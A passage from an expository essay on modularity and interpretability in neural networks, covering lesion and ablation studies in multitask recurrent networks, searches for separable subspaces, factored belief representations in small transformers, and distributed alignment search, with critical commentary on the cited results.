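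Researchers who use joint ablation have to search selectively because there are too many combinations to test. The 1,024 attention heads that Wang and Veitch probed make 523,776 pairs alone. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such search, again for damage that resembles aphasia. The search ablates each head by itself and uses a trained classifier to rank the heads by how far the model's account of the Cinderella story, or of how to make a sandwich, comes to resemble the speech of patients. It then ablates the top heads together, adding more until the classifier gives the target type of aphasia a probability above one half. Finally, it restores every head that did not need to be ablated.

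This succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, and human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90 per cent of the damaged models' answers. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably. Every head in the finished set is necessary, in that restoring any one of them brings the probability back to one half or lower.

A network with redundant parts can have many minimal sets, and finding one doesn't reveal the others. Ranking heads by their separate effects also puts a head with a good backup near the bottom, which might well happen to head 1 in the example above. Adding heads in that order tends to find the parts that have no substitute, and could completely miss a variable with two complete copies.

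## Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

Plaut and Shallice's network was trained only to read words aloud, so damaging it could only reveal differences between types of words. With a network that has learned many tasks, researchers can test whether each task has its own units or every unit contributes to every task. In 2019, a team of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks similar to those used in laboratory studies of monkeys. Some of the networks formed clear groups of specialized units and others did not. Later researchers have argued that networks without such groups can still have modules, in the form of directions of activity that each involve many units.

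### Units that specialize

The state h of a typical network in this work is a list of 256 activations, one for each unit. Every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, the network replaces it with

h′ = 0.8h + 0.2f(Wh + Vu + b)

plus a little noise. Here u is the current input, training sets W, V and b, and the activation function f acts on each unit separately. The input contains a signal to wait, a rule signal that indicates the task, and one or more stimuli. Each stimulus is a direction on a circle and arrives in one or both of two channels. The network answers with a direction, which counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target.

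Four of the tasks matter most here:

- In Anti, the network sees one stimulus and has to respond in the opposite direction.
- In DM1 (for "decision-making"), it sees two stimuli in the first channel and has to respond towards the stronger one.
- DlyDM1 is the same, but a delay separates the two stimuli, so the network has to remember the first.
- In CtxDM1, both channels contain stimuli and the network has to ignore the second channel.

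To find out which units serve which task, the team ran every stimulus condition of a task without noise and computed how much each unit's activity varied across the conditions. If V_A and V_B are a unit's variances in tasks A and B, its *fractional task variance* is

FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

A unit that varies only in task A scores +1, and a unit that varies only in task B scores −1. A unit with a variance of 0.09 in task A and 0.01 in task B scores +0.8. Like a probe, this measure doesn't show what the network uses. A unit that stays constant throughout a task has zero variance in that task, even if the network would fail the task without that constant value.

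The team grouped units by their variances across all 20 tasks, found about 15 clusters in an example network, and silenced them one at a time. Silencing one cluster impaired Anti and related tasks, and silencing two others impaired decisions about the first and second channels, respectively. The clearest case involves CtxDM1, in which the network has to ignore the second channel, and CtxDM2, in which it has to ignore the first. Some units varied mainly in CtxDM1, some mainly in CtxDM2, and some about equally in both. Silencing the CtxDM1 units abolished performance on that task but spared CtxDM2, and silencing the CtxDM2 units did the reverse. Silencing the shared units impaired every decision task. So each of these two tasks has its own units for selecting the right channel, and they share the units that make the decision.

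Whether clusters formed at all depended mostly on the activation function. *Softplus*, ln(1 + eˣ), is never negative and has no upper limit, while *tanh* runs from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. The team trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80 per cent of those with softplus, or with a similar function that sets negative values to zero, had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh cut off below zero, had only two, the fewest that the clustering algorithm could return. (None of the plain recurrent tanh networks learned all 20 tasks, so the successful ones had a more elaborate design with gates.)

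Most units in the tanh networks varied to a similar degree in both tasks of a pair. Neuroscientists call a neuron's response to a combination of variables, instead of a single one, *mixed selectivity*. Ostojic and Fusi point out that a population of mixed neurons can still have structure. If we plot each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to each variable, the points may form several clusters, each with its own typical mixture, or a single shapeless cloud.

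A network's computation can be structured even if its units don't form clusters. The 2019 team noted that linearly mixing the units of a clustered network would remove the clusters but preserve the relations between its task representations, as in the rotated code. For networks without clusters, the team recommended analysing the state as a whole.

### Dynamics that several tasks share

The lesion experiments did not explain why damage to one cluster should hurt a whole family of tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for an explanation in how the network's state moves. In their 15 tasks, the input stays constant within each period of a trial and changes only when the next period begins, for instance when the stimulus disappears and the network has to remember it. Within each period, the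 network therefore has *fixed points*, states that its update rule leaves unchanged. A *dynamical motif* is the pattern of movement around a set of fixed points that performs a computation. For example, the networks use a ring of fixed points to remember a direction. The state settles at the place on the ring that corresponds to the direction and stays there.

Two tasks share a motif if they use the same fixed points. To test this, Driscoll and colleagues blended the inputs for the two tasks,

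u = (1 − s)u₁ + su₂

and raised s from 0 to 1 in small steps, finding the fixed points again at each step. When two tasks both required memory of a direction, the ring changed smoothly from one task's version to the other's. Two tasks that required the network to sort directions into categories also shared their fixed points. But between a task with a delayed opposite response and one with an immediate response towards the stimulus, the relevant fixed point jumped. The test is one-sided, as they acknowledge. A smooth path shows that the motif is shared, but a jump doesn't show that it isn't, because a different way of blending the inputs might avoid it.

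They then lesioned motifs in a softplus network with 128 units. They measured each unit's variance in each period of each task, clustered the units, and set the output of a cluster to zero. One cluster was most active when the network gave a delayed response from memory. In the intact network, the ring then rotates into directions that the output weights read out. After the lesion, the ring hardly rotated, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points for the stimulus period of those tasks barely moved. Silencing a different cluster disrupted opposite responses and left the fixed points of a task with ordinary responses nearly unchanged.

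The lesions therefore separate parts of a task. MemoryAnti, in which the network remembers a stimulus and later responds in the opposite direction, uses one motif to reverse the direction and another to remember it, and other tasks also use each of these motifs. Whether two tasks share components thus depends on which step of each task is being compared. Driscoll and colleagues sometimes had to silence two neighbouring clusters to disable a motif, and the cut-off that separates clusters is arbitrary, so the match between motifs and groups of units is approximate.

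A training experiment supports the same division. Networks first learned two tasks that together contained the reversal and memory motifs. They then learned MemoryAnti with only the weights for its rule input adjusted and all others frozen. They learned it about as fast as networks that had been trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks lacked the reversal motif learned slowly and unreliably, but they reused the memory motif while developing a new way to reverse.

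Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs even in much larger networks without noise, so limited space may not explain the sharing. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar pattern in 20 networks trained on five tasks that involve choosing between options. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, while the fifth, which presented its options one after another and so required memory, used a nearly perpendicular one. But overlap between two tasks' subspaces is a geometric finding, and it doesn't by itself show that a lesion would hurt both tasks.

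Driscoll and colleagues also found that the relations between task periods looked much the same in tanh networks as in the others, and concluded that the clusters exist there but are "simply not aligned to unit axes". Their explanation is that motifs that could interfere with each other need perpendicular subspaces. If activations can't be negative and training penalizes high activity, giving each motif its own units provides these subspaces with the smallest penalty. With tanh, any perpendicular directions will work. Ostojic and Fusi mention other work that connects non-negative activity and metabolic energy use with alignment to single neurons.

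The cut-off tanh networks of 2019 fit this explanation poorly. Their units also couldn't go negative, but most of these networks had as few clusters as ordinary tanh networks. The penalty on activity, the gated design or the upper limit on each unit's activity could account for this. Driscoll and colleagues inferred the hidden clusters in tanh networks from patterns of variance, and lesioned only the softplus network.

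### Searching for better axes

The missing lesions are in a paper from October 2026. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for axes along which damage to a network is selective. They multiply the state by a square matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

The first block should hold what task A needs, the second what task B needs, and the residual block everything else. To ablate a block, at every time step they compute z, set the block to zero, return to the original units with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue.

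Q comes from one of three families, each of which contains the one before it:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so every block consists of whole units.
- A rotation (QᵀQ = I) allows blocks that cut across the units, but keeps all the axes perpendicular.
- A bounded invertible map also allows axes that lean towards each other. The bound applies to the condition number, which is the most that Q stretches any direction divided by the least.

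Some restriction is essential, because a search over arbitrary maps, including nonlinear ones, can find separate variables in almost any network.

A small example shows why a rotation may not be enough to separate two variables. Suppose two neurons hold a and b as (a + 0.8b, 0.6b), so that a has the direction (1, 0) and b has the direction (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees away. Projecting onto (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to b's direction, gives 0.6a. Projecting onto (0, 1), which is perpendicular to a's direction, gives 0.6b. These two axes aren't perpendicular to each other, so no rotation can use both as axes. An invertible matrix can have them as its rows, which gives z = (0.6a, 0.6b). Setting the first entry of z to zero and mapping back gives (0.8b, 0.6b), the code for b with a removed.

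For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues fit Q by minimizing

E(r_A(z_A), y_A) + E(r_B(z_B), y_B) + λR

where y_A and y_B are the correct outputs for the two tasks, E measures the error, and R keeps Q within its family. The linear readouts r_A and r_B learn along with Q. Each block therefore has to contain enough information to solve its own task. Nothing in the formula penalizes z_A for also holding information about task B, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that ablating z_A will spare task B. That makes the ablation a real test.

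### Scoring a double dissociation

They score the test with a *double dissociation index*. Let S₁ and S₂ be the drops in accuracy on each task when the network loses that task's own block, and C₁ and C₂ the drops when it loses the other task's block. Then

DDI = max( min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0 )

The index is positive only if the weaker of the two intended effects exceeds the worse of the two side effects.

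Ten tanh networks trained on a different task provide a worked example. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal indicates which to report. These are the average accuracies from one set of ablations.

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

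The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026. The index for these averages is the smaller drop minus the larger side effect, or 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. With only two possible answers, a network that guesses is right half the time, so removing a block lowers accuracy by only 0.372 if it reduces the network to guessing. The index is therefore about three-quarters of the largest value one could expect here, although Saha and colleagues describe an index near 1 as a perfect dissociation.

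Neither permutations nor rotations separated motion from colour with blocks of 2 to 50 dimensions. Only the invertible maps separated them, which suggests a layout like the leaning axes in the example above. Saha and colleagues also used regression, the traditional method, to find the single direction that best predicts each variable. The motion and colour directions explained 77 and 76 per cent of the variance and were nearly perpendicular, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

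### Anti against DM1

For their main test, Saha and colleagues trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of the earlier tasks and compared Anti with DM1, two tasks with no obvious shared step. The units behaved as they had in the 2019 study. In the softplus network, 74 per cent of units had an FTV beyond ±0.5, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh network. The double dissociation index was as follows.

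| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units, ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Whole units, by learned permutation | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The most important results are in the tanh column. Nearly a third of the units looked specialized, but removing them damaged other tasks so much that the index was zero. Rotating the axes before removing units produced a clear double dissociation in the same network. This is direct evidence that tasks can be separable in a network without relying on separate units, and it supports what Driscoll and colleagues had inferred from variance.

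In the softplus column, the index falls from 0.73 for rotations to 0.70 for linear maps. Saha and colleagues don't mention this fall and describe the index as increasing from units through rotations to linear maps. Every rotation is also an invertible linear map, with a condition number of 1, so the best invertible map can't be worse than the best rotation. The fall must therefore come from how they fitted or measured the maps, not from the network's geometry.

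Their procedure can produce this result. The search for an invertible map starts from the rotation already found, and every 100 rounds they keep the version with the largest intended drops in accuracy. That criterion ignores unintended drops, so a map that increases both kinds can replace the rotation and then score lower on the index. Sampling error may also contribute, since each accuracy comes from 500 trials and a difference of 0.03 between two such scores is small.

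The nesting also means that each score is only a lower bound on what its family can achieve. Ranking whole units by FTV failed, with an index of 0.00, but the learned permutation did slightly better, at 0.08. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose 15 units out of 256, and no search has tried them all, so a better permutation might exist. However, the gap between 0.08 and the rotation's 0.37 makes it unlikely that whole units would do as well as a rotation.

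The size of the tanh network's improvement from 0.37 with rotations to 0.47 with invertible maps is less certain. The invertible-map figures, 0.70 and 0.47, are the best that Saha and colleagues obtained across all the block sizes and condition-number limits they tried. The best of many noisy results tends to be inflated, so selection may account for some of the improvement.

If tanh networks had the same modules as softplus networks, only rotated away from the unit axes, the right rotation would recover the same index, about 0.7. The best result for tanh is well below that, so either the search missed the right rotation or the two tasks are more entangled in the tanh network. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because softplus activations are positive while tanh activations fall on both sides of zero. Setting a rotated block to zero in a softplus network can leave units with negative values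 that the network hardly ever produces by itself, and this harsher damage may explain part of the higher softplus score.

### Could the search have manufactured the modules?

Saha and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence against the concern that a flexible enough map might separate any two things an experimenter chooses. They begin with pairs of tasks that should not be separable. DlyDM1 includes everything that DM1 requires, so damage that abolishes DM1 should also harm DlyDM1. For this pair, the highest index over all the invertible maps was 0.052 with softplus and 0.000 with tanh. For DM1 and CtxDM1, which share the comparison of two stimuli, it was only 0.048 and 0.002. These failures to separate the tasks fit the shared motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found.

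In the motion and colour networks, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261. For each fitted map, 100 random maps stretched space by the same amounts but in different directions, and these had an average index of 0.0009. Refitting the maps after shuffling the correct answers gave 0.010. So neither the flexibility of the map nor the fitting procedure is enough to produce this result, which depends on how the network's activity relates to the real task.

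These are good controls, but the random maps and shuffled answers come from the motion and colour networks, not from Anti and DM1. They address the worry that the method would find modules for meaningless targets. They don't show that the division it finds for meaningful targets is unique or privileged, since another choice of Q might divide the same state differently and score just as well.

In the table of ablations above, removing the residual block lowered motion and colour accuracy by about 0.15 each. Saha and colleagues conclude that the block holds or supports information that both tasks share, or extra copies of information held elsewhere. If it contains a decision step that both tasks need, the tasks are only partly separable, like CtxDM1 and CtxDM2, which have both private and common units. If it contains copies, each task is more widely spread than its own block suggests. Ablating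 one block at a time can't distinguish these possibilities. Ablating the residual block together with the motion or colour block might, but a network without its motion block is already close to guessing, so a further drop in motion accuracy would be hard to detect.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same three families to existing image and language models, but tested them differently. They checked which images or sentences lie close together in each block, rather than removing a block and seeing what the model failed at. Their abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support.

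For images, they redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, and trained Q to place images with the same content close together in one block and images with the same style close together in the other. They tested it on 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. To calculate a selectivity ratio for style, they took each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block, counted how many had the same style, and divided this by the corresponding count in the content block. They calculated the ratio for content in the same way. A ratio of 1 means that the blocks don't differ.

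For language models, one block should group sentences with the same grammatical structure, and the other should group sentences with the same meaning. The score is the proportion by which the right block outperforms the wrong one at retrieving a match as the nearest neighbour. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 means the wrong block never retrieves a match. The table shows the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer, and Pythia 410M, a language model with 410 million parameters.

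| | Style ratio | Content ratio | Structure score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

(Saha and colleagues attribute the language results to GPT-2 XL in their main text and to Pythia 410M in the caption. The caption is right, because the numbers match those for Pythia in their full results. GPT-2 XL scored 0.95 for structure and 0.79 for meaning with an invertible map, and 0 for both with a permutation.)

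Permutations helped little on Swin-Base and rotations helped much more, as in the tanh networks. Invertible maps did much better than rotations for images, but no better for meaning in Pythia. Some of the invertible maps for images had condition numbers of around 10,000, which means they stretched some directions about 10,000 times as much as others. The method failed on the ResNets, an older family of image networks, where both ratios stayed close to 1 for nearly every map.

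The ratios also overstate how separate the blocks are. When Saha and colleagues looked only at the single nearest neighbour in Swin-Base, the one retrieved with the style block had the same content about 69 per cent as often as the one retrieved with the content block. The style block therefore still contains considerable information about content. In a separate experiment, the method failed, as it should, to separate an image's exact content from its category. Separating them is impossible in principle because the content determines the category.

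Sentences pose a further difficulty because a block may group them by shared words. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share many words. They find it more striking that the other block captures structure, since sentences with the same structure rarely have the same word in the same position. But their examples of matching structure, one about whales surfacing and another about dolphins hunting, both contain "through", "their" and "when". Sentences like these could share several words in different positions if one starts with a longer name. Saha and colleagues represent each sentence by averaging over all its tokens, so shared function words could account for some of the similarity.

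Comparisons with brain scans offer some outside support. The style block predicted activity in early visual areas better than the content block did, while the content block better predicted activity in areas involved in recognizing objects. The meaning block predicted activity in language areas better than the structure block did, although the undivided sentence vector predicted it best. These results show that the blocks contain different information. To test whether the models use the blocks separately, one would have to remove the content block and see whether the model can no longer recognize objects but can still judge textures. Saha and colleagues suggest this experiment as a next step.

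## Independent hidden processes in a small transformer

Saha and colleagues had to search for axes because nobody knew how their networks should represent motion or colour. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty in *Transformers learn factored representations* by building the data themselves. Five hidden processes generated every token, and their rules determine exactly what an ideal predictor must track. The researchers could therefore calculate, before training, what a transformer's activity should look like if it represents the five processes separately and if it doesn't.

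### Five processes behind each token

Three of the five processes are copies of Mess3, which has hidden states 0, 1 and 2. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6, or each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2. The remaining two processes are Bloch Walks, which emit one of four symbols at each step. A Bloch Walk has no finite set of hidden states, but two numbers can summarize all the information its past contains about its future.

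The five symbols together form one token, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 different tokens. The transformer receives only the token's number, and nothing in the input indicates that the number stands for five symbols. It is trained to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens.

An ideal predictor needs a *belief* about each process. For Mess3, this is a list of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. If b is the current belief, written as a row, the belief after the next symbol is

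b′ = bT / (sum of the entries of bT)

Here T is the matrix for that symbol. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting the symbol. If the belief starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the process emits 0, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second 0 then changes the belief to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a 1 instead changes it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible histories form a fractal pattern. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found this pattern in a linear projection of the final residual stream of a transformer trained on Mess3. With five processes, the model has to represent five beliefs at once.

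### Two codes for the same beliefs

The model could hold its beliefs about the processes in a joint code, which gives the probability of every combination of hidden states. N processes with d states each have dᴺ combinations. The probabilities must sum to 1, so they vary in dᴺ − 1 dimensions. The model could instead use a factored code, which holds a separate belief about each process. Each belief varies in d − 1 dimensions, for a total of N(d − 1). In this experiment N is 5 and d is 3, so the joint code needs 242 dimensions and the factored code needs 10.

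When the processes are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities, and the two codes contain the same information. Take two processes with two hidden states each, and let p and q be the probabilities that each is in its first state. The factored code is (p, q). The joint code is

(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q))

which is a linear recoding of the product code (a, b, ab) from the toy example. The beliefs are therefore coupled under swaps along fixed directions, while in the factored code each has its own axis. This makes the dimension count a test of separability as well.

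### What each measurement can distinguish

Shai and colleagues first fitted a linear regression from the activity after the last layer to the true belief about each process. The regression recovered all five beliefs, and its error fell during training. But either code would produce this result. In the joint code above, the first two entries add up to pq + p(1 − q) = p, so a linear readout can recover p even if the model doesn't represent it separately.

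The number of dimensions does distinguish the codes. To measure it, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, and counted how many of these directions account for 95 per cent of the variance.

| | Factored code | Joint code | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can linear regression recover every belief? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
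| Dimensions for 95% of the variance | 10 | 135 | 11 |

Before training, the count was about 100. It dropped below 10 early in training and then settled at 11. The remaining 5 per cent of the variance could still contain small terms like pq, which may matter despite their size, but most of the activity is clearly not a joint code.

For the third kind of evidence, Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time. They kept the symbols of four processes fixed, tried many sequences for the fifth, and subtracted the average activity. After repeating this with many settings of the other four, they found the directions in which the activity varied.

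The toy example shows why this distinguishes the codes. After a linear recoding, the joint code is (p, q, pq). With q fixed, changing p moves the state along (1, 0, q). This direction depends on q, so across different values of q the movements span two dimensions, the first and third entries. The third entry also changes when q changes, so the two processes share it and use three dimensions in total. In the factored code, each process uses one dimension and they share none, for a total of two.

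In the trained transformer, the dimension counts for the five processes added up to 14, and the combined data occupied 12 dimensions. Before training, the sum was much larger than the combined count. Shai and colleagues treat nearly equal numbers as a sign that the subspaces are perpendicular, but the numbers are equal whenever the subspaces share no direction. The two axes in the discussion of Saha and colleagues' method would also pass this test, although they are only 37 degrees apart.

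A separate measure, the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, does test whether they are perpendicular. It is 0 if they are and 1 if the larger contains the smaller. During training it fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, although only for the first two components of each process, which were enough to recover most of each belief.

The total of 14 dimensions exceeds the predicted 10 partly because each Bloch Walk spreads over about four. The model may be storing some information about the latest symbol along with the belief. The token embeddings, the vectors the transformer starts its computation from, have about 12 substantial dimensions, as expected if they represent symbols instead of beliefs. Each process with three symbols would need two dimensions, and each process with four would need three.

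### Was there room for a joint code?

The transformer in the main experiments had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream. That is too narrow for the 242 dimensions of the joint code, or even for the 135 that hold 95 per cent of its variance. So this model alone can't show whether training favours factoring or whether the model factored only because the joint code didn't fit.

The widest models had a residual stream of 480 dimensions, about twice what the joint code needs, and their activity still followed the factored prediction. Using sequences of 33 or 101 tokens also made no meaningful difference. The results for plain recurrent networks were less clear-cut. Ten dimensions explained about 95 per cent of the variance in a network with 32 units, but a network with 64 units needed about 16. A network with 256 units was large enough for the joint code but was still considerably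 closer to the factored code.

Some of the factoring that Shai and colleagues found may come from the way transformers produce probabilities, rather than from a general tendency to hold beliefs separately. Width doesn't address this possibility. If the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its log-probability is a sum of five terms. A transformer's scores for the next token are linear in the final residual stream (normalization aside), so the stream has to supply five separate sets of log-probabilities at that point, and the output doesn't require products like pq. Shai and colleagues took their main measurements just before the model computes these scores.

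The embeddings are some evidence against this explanation, because they are already arranged by symbol and process before the first layer. But an embedding reflects only the current token, while a belief depends on the whole history, so counting dimensions and measuring angles in the middle layers would be a better test.

### Dependent data and coupled beliefs

To test whether a network couples variables that are correlated in its training data, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, in which the symbol that one process emits sets the parameters of the next. The processes now depend on each other, but the factored code still loses no information, because each token reveals all five symbols. An ideal predictor can therefore determine which parameters applied at every step and update each belief separately. The trained transformer again used about 10 dimensions, and regression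 again recovered all five beliefs.

The influence can even run in both directions. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of processes in which each one's symbol is the other's next input. They proved that if the beliefs about the two processes start out independent, they stay independent for anyone who sees both streams of symbols.

Hiding one of the streams changes this. The predictor then has to guess the missing symbols, and each guess affects its beliefs about both processes. In one family of examples, the ideal beliefs needed 8 dimensions for 95 per cent of their variance when both streams were visible, and about 22 when one was hidden. Transformers trained on the full data used 16 dimensions on average, compared with 28 or 27 when they were missing one stream or the other. The models with less information had the higher count in all ten comparisons.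 (At a threshold of 80 per cent the difference disappeared, so the extra dimensions carry little of the variance.)

Noise can also couple beliefs. Suppose two hidden bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a token normally reports both correctly, but half the time a random one of the four possible tokens replaces it. An observer who sees "0, 0" then has coupled beliefs about the two bits.

| Hidden bits | Correct belief | Product of the separate beliefs |
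|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| 0, 1 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 1, 0 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 1, 1 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Taken separately, each bit has a 0.75 probability of being 0. But if the observer learns that the first bit is 1, the token must have been random, and the probability that the second bit is 0 drops to 0.5. A factored code cannot represent this dependence, so it loses information.

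Shai and colleagues added noise of this kind to the five independent processes, replacing between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the tokens. At every noise level, the transformer's activity first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 per cent noise, it stayed near 10 dimensions. With 10 per cent or more, it gradually spread into more dimensions as the model's predictions improved. Even at 50 per cent, the final pattern resembled the factored code more than the joint one.

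They interpret this as a bias towards factoring, which holds early in training even when it makes predictions worse. A more modest reading is that networks learn the strongest regularities first. Learning the patterns within each process probably reduces the error much more than learning the correlations between processes, so a network would learn the patterns earlier even without a preference for separate parts. The early drop below 10 dimensions in the noiseless experiment fits this reading, since it suggests the network had not yet learned even all the separate beliefs. For the noisy data, the evidence is also only the number of dimensions, and a low number alone doesn't show that each process has its own subspace.

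Variables that are correlated in the data aren't necessarily coupled in the model. An ideal predictor needs to track hidden processes jointly only if its beliefs about them are dependent given everything it has seen, and a real network may use a factored code even then. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) make a related point about single neurons. They derived exact conditions under which the neurons of an optimal linear autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its own input, specialize in separate variables. The conditions concern the variables' ranges, roughly which combinations of values occur, and don't require statistical independence.

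When a model represents two variables as correlated, it is unclear what it would mean to change its belief about only one of them. In the table, evidence that the first bit is 1 should also change the belief about the second bit. If an experimenter changed the first belief and the second changed too, they might mistake a correct inference for a side effect. The same problem arises when people steer correlated concepts in language models.

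### Changing one belief

Shai and colleagues have only geometric evidence, which shows that the five beliefs lie in separate subspaces. They did not change the activity in one subspace and measure the effect on predictions, so they did not show that the model uses the beliefs separately.

Transplanting activity from a donor run into the first process's subspace could test whether the code is factored and the model uses it that way. If so, the predicted probabilities for the first process's next symbol should become the donor's, and those for the other four processes should stay the same. If the other four also changed, the beliefs would be coupled under this intervention. If the first process's prediction didn't change, the model would be getting its information about that process from somewhere else.

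Ehrlich and colleagues did something very close to this with their feedback loops, using a four-layer transformer of the same width. They first fitted a model of the activity h after the last layer,

h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the true beliefs about the two processes, and c, E₁ and E₂ come from regression. To replace the first belief with the belief b₁′ from another sequence, they added E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to the activity. They then compared the model's output with the correct prediction for the new combination of beliefs. If D is the distance between two probability distributions (they used the KL divergence), their score is

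1 − D(edited output, target) / D(unedited output, target)

An edit that does nothing scores 0, and one that matches the target exactly scores 1. When a Mess3 process was paired with a simpler two-state process, editing either belief scored about 0.98. Changing a belief partway gave predictions close to the correct ones for the intermediate belief. Since the target requires the other process's prediction to stay the same, the high score is strong evidence that the two beliefs are separable.

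The regression predicts activity from beliefs, the reverse of a probe, and Ehrlich and colleagues report that this was crucial. The directions their probes used to read a belief were nearly perpendicular to the directions along which editing the activity worked. An experimenter who edited along a probe's directions could easily and mistakenly conclude that the model doesn't use the belief.

The subspaces for the two processes also overlapped considerably, by between 0.13 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 across the experiments. Most of the edits still worked, so beliefs can be separable without being perpendicular, as with the leaning axes.

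Some edits failed. Two of the loops contained a two-state process that emits one of its symbols only when it resets. In one loop, the edits scored 0.74 and 0.90. In the other, changing the belief about the resetting process scored 0.69, but changing the belief about its Mess3 partner scored −0.41, meaning the output ended up further from the target than with no edit. That edit had corrupted the encoding of the resetting process, and removing the part that overlapped with this encoding raised the score only to 0.14. The theory predicts separate beliefs for these loops too, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why the edits failed.

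Even the successful edits were made after the last layer, where only normalization and the linear readout remain. They show that the readout uses the beliefs separately, but not that the earlier layers update them separately as new tokens arrive. Testing the updates would require a transplant in an earlier layer, preferably with predictions measured several tokens later.

A belief is also hard to distinguish from the prediction that follows from it. In Shai and colleagues' processes, each belief corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for the next symbol, so a model that represented only those probabilities would pass the same tests. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes experiments on this problem in much larger models. The researchers steered a belief at one layer and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. Because beliefs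 contain the next-token probabilities, such an effect could come entirely from those probabilities. The researchers therefore also steered beliefs in a direction that leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged, and report that this had a distinctive effect on the models' representations.

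## Changing one concept in a language model and checking the others

Ehrlich and colleagues could change one belief at a time because they knew the true beliefs for every sequence and could fit a regression to them. Nobody has a formula for the contents of an ordinary language model. But a researcher often knows which answers should change if only one concept changed, and can use those answers to search for the directions that represent that concept.

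### Learning which directions to swap

Geiger and colleagues' version of this search, *distributed alignment search*, keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a subspace for one variable.

1. The researcher chooses a site, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer, and a number k of directions to look for.
2. A matrix W holds these directions as its rows. The rows have length 1, are perpendicular to each other and start out random.
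3. The network reads a donor and a recipient, which have the vectors h′ and h at the chosen site. The researcher replaces h with h + WᵀW(h′ − h). The recipient now has the donor's coordinates along the k directions, and the rest of h is unchanged.
4. The network finishes the recipient's run. The researcher compares its output with the *counterfactual* answer, which is the one that would be right if only the chosen variable had the donor's value.
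5. Gradient descent adjusts W to make that answer more likely, and the cycle repeats with other pairs.

In the rotated code from the toy example, the right W for the variable a is the single row (1/√2, 1/√2). With this W, step 3 is the swap along the a-axis that changed a but not b.

The usual score is the share of transplants that produce the counterfactual answer. In the task about matched and mismatched pairs, where guessing scores 50 per cent, the learned rotation scored 100 per cent in the first hidden layer. An exhaustive search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 60 per cent, and rounding the learned rotation to the nearest arrangement of whole neurons gave 73 per cent. Rotations scored at most 67 per cent in the second layer and were close to guessing in the third. By then the network had presumably merged the two comparisons into its answer.

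A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the subspace holds the variable in the form the researcher intended. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an early transformer, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The model was apparently passing both words forward for later layers to compare. When they tried to split the matched-pairs network's subspace in the same way, the result was no better than guessing, so that subspace did seem to hold the relation itself.

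They also ran the search on untrained networks. It failed in small networks, but in very wide ones it could raise the score above chance, so width alone can make a search look somewhat successful.

### One city with six attributes

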